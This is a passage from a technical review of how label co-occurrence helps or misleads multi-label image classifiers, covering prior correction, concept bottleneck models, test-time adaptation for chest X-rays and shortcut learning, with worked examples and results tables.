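Zhu and colleagues give examples of how context can help identify an ambiguous object. A device with a screen is probably a computer if it is next to a keyboard, and a television if it is next to a remote control. A board is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard on a street.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) compares such cues to the prevalence of a disease. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is correct for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. Only about 8% of those who test positive have the disease, but a doctor who ignored how rare it is would estimate 90%. A companion label also changes the starting odds of the label being predicted, so a classifier that ignores it can make the same kind of mistake.

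Ordinary photographs seldom leave much doubt about which labels apply. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave C-Tran half of the labels in each COCO image, its mAP on the rest rose by only half a point. But a classifier can also be uncertain because it was trained on few images, and co-occurrence may help more in that case.

### Gains from adding co-occurrence

Rawlekar, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2024) tested this on small collections in *Improving Multi-label Recognition using Class Co-Occurrence Probabilities*. They kept the vision-language model CLIP fixed and scored each label separately by comparing parts of the image with learned text prompts. A graph network then mixed the scores, using the probability of each label given each other label in the training data, and added the result to the original scores. Unlike ML-GCN's graph, this one is still used after training, so a high score for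 one label in an image directly changes the others.

The table gives the mAP. DualCoOp is an earlier method that also uses CLIP but predicts each label separately.

| Collection | DualCoOp | With co-occurrence | With co-occurrence and extra weight on rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 5% of the training images | 70.2 | Not given | 72.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 94.0 | Not given | 94.4 |
| FoodSeg103 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
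| UNIMIB | 58.1 | 64.4 | 72.2 |

Co-occurrence explains only part of the largest gain, which was 14.1 points on UNIMIB, a collection of 1,027 food images. Weighting rare labels adds 7.8 of those points. On Pascal VOC, where the separate predictions were already good, the whole method adds 0.4 points.

Rawlekar and colleagues also tested the ten labels that DualCoOp recognised worst. Without the weighting, using co-occurrence raised the F1 score on these labels from 24.3 to 44.9 on UNIMIB, but only from 16.5 to 18.7 on FoodSeg103. Choosing the labels DualCoOp recognised worst favours any method compared with it. SCPNet, which does not use co-occurrence counts, also scored higher than DualCoOp on the same UNIMIB labels, at 32.5.

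A comparison on COCO avoids this problem. Rawlekar and colleagues measured each label's average precision before and after the graph network and found that it rose more for labels with stronger links to their three most frequent companions. This supports the premise that companions carry information. But the training and test images came from the same collections, so none of these results shows whether that information stays correct for images from other collections.

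### Correcting one label to update others

Co-occurrence can help more when a person supplies a label that is unclear from the image. Concept bottleneck models let a user correct an attribute before the model gives its final answer, but in the standard design the correction changes no other attribute.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, links the attributes through K hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of attributes:

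P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · Πⱼ P(cⱼ | k, x)

Here c is the list of attributes and πₖ(x) is the probability that image x belongs to group k. Within a group, the attributes are independent. If a user sets attribute i to the value v, the model multiplies each πₖ(x) by P(cᵢ = v | k, x) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Park's example is earrings and necklaces, which go together because both suit a dressed-up appearance. Suppose that, based on a picture, there is a 50% chance that someone is dressed up. Dressed-up people wear earrings with probability 0.8 and a necklace with probability 0.75, while other people wear them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.25. The model therefore gives the necklace a probability of 0.5. If a user confirms the earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises to 0.8, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the picture had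 already shown with 99% certainty that the person was dressed up, confirming the earrings would raise the probability of a necklace only from 0.745 to 0.749.

After five corrections, Park's model identified species in the CUB bird photographs with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for an earlier model that links attributes through a Gaussian distribution and 76.8% for a standard model. Before any correction the differences were much smaller, with Park's model at 72.4% and the standard one at 67.3%. An experiment on CIFAR-100 isolates the effect of the hidden groups. With one group, the attributes are independent given the image. Increasing the number of groups from one to ten raised the average accuracy over a series of corrections from 44.8% to 48.9%, but raised the accuracy of the attributes before any correction by only about 0.3 points.

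CUB is an unusually favourable test because every bird of a species gets the same attribute labels. A few corrections can therefore almost identify the species, and the links between attributes are the same in training and testing. If those links changed, an accurate correction to one attribute could make the predictions for others worse.

A false correction can also spread. When Park reversed 20% of the users' answers on CUB, the average accuracy over the series of corrections was 82.3% for the model with hidden groups and 83.0% for the standard one, so the advantage disappeared. When Park included the error rate in the update, the advantage returned and the model with hidden groups reached 93.7%, because an answer that conflicts with the others then has less influence.

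Developers can also add such links to an existing model. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) froze a trained model and added a module that predicts how its attributes vary together. On CUB, the only dataset they used, average accuracy over a series of corrections rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with 136 for a full model of the same type. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which the researchers suggest could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

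### Replacing the training frequencies

The premise that co-occurrence will stay the same is the weakest of the three. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* that findings appear together at different rates in different X-ray collections. Besides trusting the old frequencies or discarding them, a developer can replace them with the new ones.

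Let y be a whole combination of labels. Bayes' rule gives its probability in the training population:

P_train(y | x) = P(x | y) · P_train(y) / P_train(x)

The same formula holds for the new population, with P_new in place of P_train. Under correlation shift, each combination of labels looks the same as before, so P(x | y) does not change. Dividing one formula by the other removes it:

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) · P_new(y) / P_train(y)

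The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The probability of a single label is then the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that contain it.

The earlier correction of the blurred smiling face is a special case in which the smile is certain. Suppose instead that the whole face is blurred, the visual evidence is 2 to 1 for a smile and 5 to 1 against glasses, and the two attributes have become independent.

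| Combination | Training frequency | Classifier's output | New frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile and glasses | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Smile only | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Glasses only | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The correction raises the probability of a smile from 0.38 to 0.67 and lowers the probability of glasses from 0.26 to 0.17. The classifier originally predicted "no smile" because it also counted the evidence against glasses as evidence against a smile.

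A standard multi-label classifier outputs only the separate probabilities, 0.38 and 0.26, not the third column. Multiplying these to estimate the probability of each combination assumes that the labels are independent given the image, which is false for this face. Correcting those estimates would give glasses a probability of 0.34, twice the right value. The method therefore needs a classifier that predicts combinations.

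Sun and colleagues trained such classifiers for two labels at a time. One test used fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex in CheXpert, with labels that agreed in 95% of the training scans. They varied the agreement from 100% to 0%. The standard classifier's AUC fell steadily as the agreement moved away from its training value, while the AUC of classifiers designed to ignore sex stayed level. The corrected classifier matched the classifiers that ignored sex when the labels were independent, and beat them when the labels were strongly correlated in either direction.

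In the smiles and glasses example, a classifier that ignores smiles is wrong on 16.7% of faces. A classifier that uses smiles and is given the current rate at which the two labels agree is wrong on only 10% when that rate is 90%. It is also wrong on only 10% when the rate is 10%, because a smile is then strong evidence against glasses.

The results were less favourable on four standard benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds, where the frequencies of the combinations changed a lot between training and testing. On CelebA and a set of sentence pairs, it was about the same as with the standard classifier. On a collection of online comments, it fell from 88.0% to 85.0%.

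### Estimating the new frequencies

The correction requires the new frequencies, and the new images usually have no labels. Sun and colleagues estimate the frequencies with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the training frequencies.
2. Use the current frequencies to correct the classifier's output for every new image.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the images to get new frequencies.
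4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

Suppose smiles are always clear, the visual evidence about glasses is 5 to 1, and the two attributes have become independent. EM starts from the training agreement of 90%. Its estimate falls to 81% after one round, then to 71%, 63% and 57%, and approaches the true value of 50%.

If the network used only the smile, the estimate would stay at 90%, so EM corrects outdated statistics but not over-reliance. To prevent over-reliance, Sun and colleagues train the network as if all combinations were equally common, and restore the training frequencies afterwards. They also calibrate the network's probabilities to match the actual rates, because EM treats those probabilities as exact.

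The number of possible label combinations makes all this difficult. Even the 14 labels in CheXpert have 16,384. The correction would divide by zero for any combination that never occurs in training, and rare combinations make it unstable. With 29 training images of skis without a person, chance alone gives that combination's frequency a standard error of about 19% of its value. Sun and colleagues can add small imaginary counts to stabilise the new frequencies, but these do not supply information about missing combinations.

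*Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) studies how to estimate label frequencies in unlabelled data, and reports that treating the labels independently gives worse estimates than necessary. Estimating each frequency separately would be much easier, but even perfect separate estimates would miss a pure correlation shift, which leaves each label's own frequency unchanged.

Leaving labels out creates a different problem, because the method assumes that each combination looks the same in both populations. That assumption is more plausible when the combination includes every factor that affects the image, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that adding factors also makes each step harder. Newer work on single-label problems relies on similar assumptions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) assumes that each class looks the same as before. *A generalized approach to label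 shift* (2025) describes a broader version, in which the class and some input features may change together, but the distribution of the other features given the class and those features stays the same.

### Adapting to a new hospital

Jeong and colleagues use co-occurrence differently, to choose which scans a classifier should learn from at a new hospital. Their method, CoWA, needs no labels from the new hospital and no scans from the old one.

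1. Run the classifier on a batch of 64 new scans and turn its predictions into yes-or-no answers.
2. Count how often it reports each pair of findings together, over all batches so far. Divide the share of scans with both findings by √(share with the first × share with the second), and set each finding's value with itself to 1. Call the resulting table M.
3. For each scan, multiply the predicted probabilities of every pair of findings to get a similar table, m.
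4. Give the scan the weight exp(−d/τ), where d is the sum of squared differences between m and M, and τ is a setting. The minimum weight is 0.01.
5. Adjust the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident, especially on scans with a high weight.

The table gives the mean AUC over five or six findings. AdaBN only updates the network's normalisation statistics to match the new scans. TENT also makes the predictions more confident, but it weights every scan equally.

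| Training and new collection | No adaptation | AdaBN | TENT | CoWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 66.7 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| CheXpert to VinDr-CXR | 80.5 | 84.6 | 74.4 | 85.6 |
| CheXpert to NIH | 64.6 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| NIH to MIMIC-CXR | 64.2 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.5 |
| NIH to VinDr-CXR | 80.6 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| NIH to CheXpert | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

CoWA outperformed the unadapted classifier in all six cases, by 2.6 points on average. AdaBN, a simpler method that doesn't use co-occurrence, gained 1.8 points, about 0.9 less than CoWA. But when the classifier moved from NIH to CheXpert, CoWA lowered its AUC for pneumothorax by 5.1 points, from 71.2 to 66.1. The largest drop for RoTTA, another method Jeong and colleagues tested, was 4.6 points, although they write that only CoWA avoids severe drops on individual findings.

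If findings co-occur differently at the new hospital, CoWA can partly adapt, because it builds M from predictions on the new scans. But those predictions may still reflect the old co-occurrence. In the example with smiles and glasses, the classifier initially predicts glasses on every smiling face and on no others. Step 2 would therefore record perfect agreement, although the true agreement is 50%, and CoWA would then give less weight to any face whose predictions broke the false pattern. EM avoids this false agreement by keeping the probabilities and dividing out the training frequencies.

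Jeong and colleagues checked whether M moves towards the new hospital's pattern. In the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, M came closer to a reference table from a network trained on MIMIC-CXR. This is one case, and the reference table also consists of predictions. They acknowledge that dataset biases may affect the estimated patterns. None of the six tests changes only label co-occurrence.

The weight formula is also questionable because, as printed, it gives more weight to scans with many findings and marks healthy patients' scans as unreliable. A scan with no predicted findings has values near 0 in m, while each finding's value with itself in M is 1. With six findings, d is about 6 or more. Even at the largest τ tested, 0.5, the formula gives a weight of at most about 0.000006, so the scan gets the minimum weight. The published plot shows a wider range of weights, so the code may scale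 d differently.

The plot also shows a larger area under the precision-recall curve for scans with higher weights. Like average precision, this area is larger when findings are more common, so it would rise if those scans had more findings, even if the predictions were no better.

### Deciding which correlations to remove

Before removing a correlation, someone has to decide whether it is unstable, and data from one hospital cannot show this. Fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart often share a medical cause, while the presence of a chest drain depends on whether a doctor has already treated the patient. Comparing several hospitals can help, but even if they agree, the next one may differ. Accuracy may not be the only consideration. Sun and colleagues note that equal-treatment rules may forbid using some attributes, such as a patient's sex, even if they improve predictions.

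Removing a classifier's reliance on co-occurrence also requires training images of rare label combinations. If two labels always appear together, the training set has no images of one without the other. For other labels, images without any of the usual companions become rarer with each additional companion. If a label appears with each of three companions 95% of the time, and the companions are otherwise unrelated, only one in 8,000 of its images lacks all three. Generating the missing images can introduce new correlations. In one case, a classifier trained on edited X-rays learned to treat one finding as evidence against another.

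### Several shortcuts at once

Weakening one shortcut can also expose another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this problem. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or rural background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, and both fail to match in only 0.25%.

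The table gives accuracy at the training frequencies, then the change in percentage points when one or both cues do not match the car. gDRO focuses training on the group with the worst results, SUBG discards images until all groups are equally large, and DFR retrains only the last layer. DI also uses labels for the cues.

| Method | Cues labelled | Accuracy | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
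|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| gDRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| gDRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DI | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| SUBG | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Given labels for the object only, all four methods reduced errors caused by the object but increased errors on mismatched backgrounds. Li and colleagues conclude that weakening one shortcut strengthens the other.

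The numbers support a weaker conclusion for some methods. When only the background is misleading, the standard network can still use the object to find the right answer. A method that removes the object also removes this help, so errors rise even if the network relies on the background no more than before. Averaging over matching and mismatched objects avoids this problem. By that measure, a mismatched background lowers accuracy by 37 points for the standard network, 38 for DI, 39 for DFR, 44 for gDRO and 64 for SUBG. Only SUBG clearly relies more on the background, but all four methods still make more errors than the standard network when only the background is misleading.

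Labelling both cues largely solves the problem but lowers ordinary accuracy. SUBG's accuracy falls to 71.1% because cutting every group to the size of the rarest leaves only 1% of the training images.

Li and colleagues also studied natural shortcuts in ImageNet, a large collection with one label per image. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The test set with these watermarks is called ImageNet-W.

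The evidence that remedies strengthen other shortcuts is weaker here. Training with altered backgrounds reduced reliance on backgrounds, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so this difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly less than before, by 25.0 points instead of 25.4.

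Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, along with a classifier that sets each layer's weight. Its accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7%, and fell by at most 5.9 points when the cues did not match. It needs no labels for individual images, but developers must know the kinds of shortcut in advance.

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied unknown shortcuts. They found that networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. On altered test images, a network trained with both cues did better than one trained with only the background cue, but worse than one trained with only the watermark cue. They infer that removing a weak shortcut may make a network more dependent on a strong one. As a remedy, they hide random parts of the image from the network's attention during training.

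A multi-label classifier has many such cues for each label. In the replication by Kim and colleagues, the "skis" label depended about equally on people and on snow, so a remedy that addressed only the reliance on people could leave the snow shortcut intact.

### Choosing what to do

The choice depends on how stable the correlation is, how clear the visual evidence is, and which error costs more. With accurate probabilities, the cheapest rule is to report a label when its probability exceeds

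cost of a false report / (cost of a false report + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false report, the threshold for reporting a label is 0.1. Changing the threshold does not correct a probability based on the wrong frequencies. When the right frequencies are unknown, a companion label's absence should not lower the label's score if misses are worse, and its presence should not raise the score if false reports are worse.

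| Correlation | Visual evidence | Costlier error | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable across sites | Clear | Either | Keep the standard classifier, since the companion changes few answers |
| Stable across sites | Weak | Either | Use the companion, and set the threshold from the costs |
| Changes, but new frequencies are available | Weak | Either | Replace the training frequencies, then set the threshold |
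| Changes unpredictably | Clear | Either | Train the classifier to ignore the companion, at little cost in accuracy |
| Changes unpredictably | Weak | Miss | Predict with and without the companion, use the higher probability, and have a person check doubtful cases |
| Changes unpredictably | Weak | False report | Report the label only if its own evidence is strong enough |
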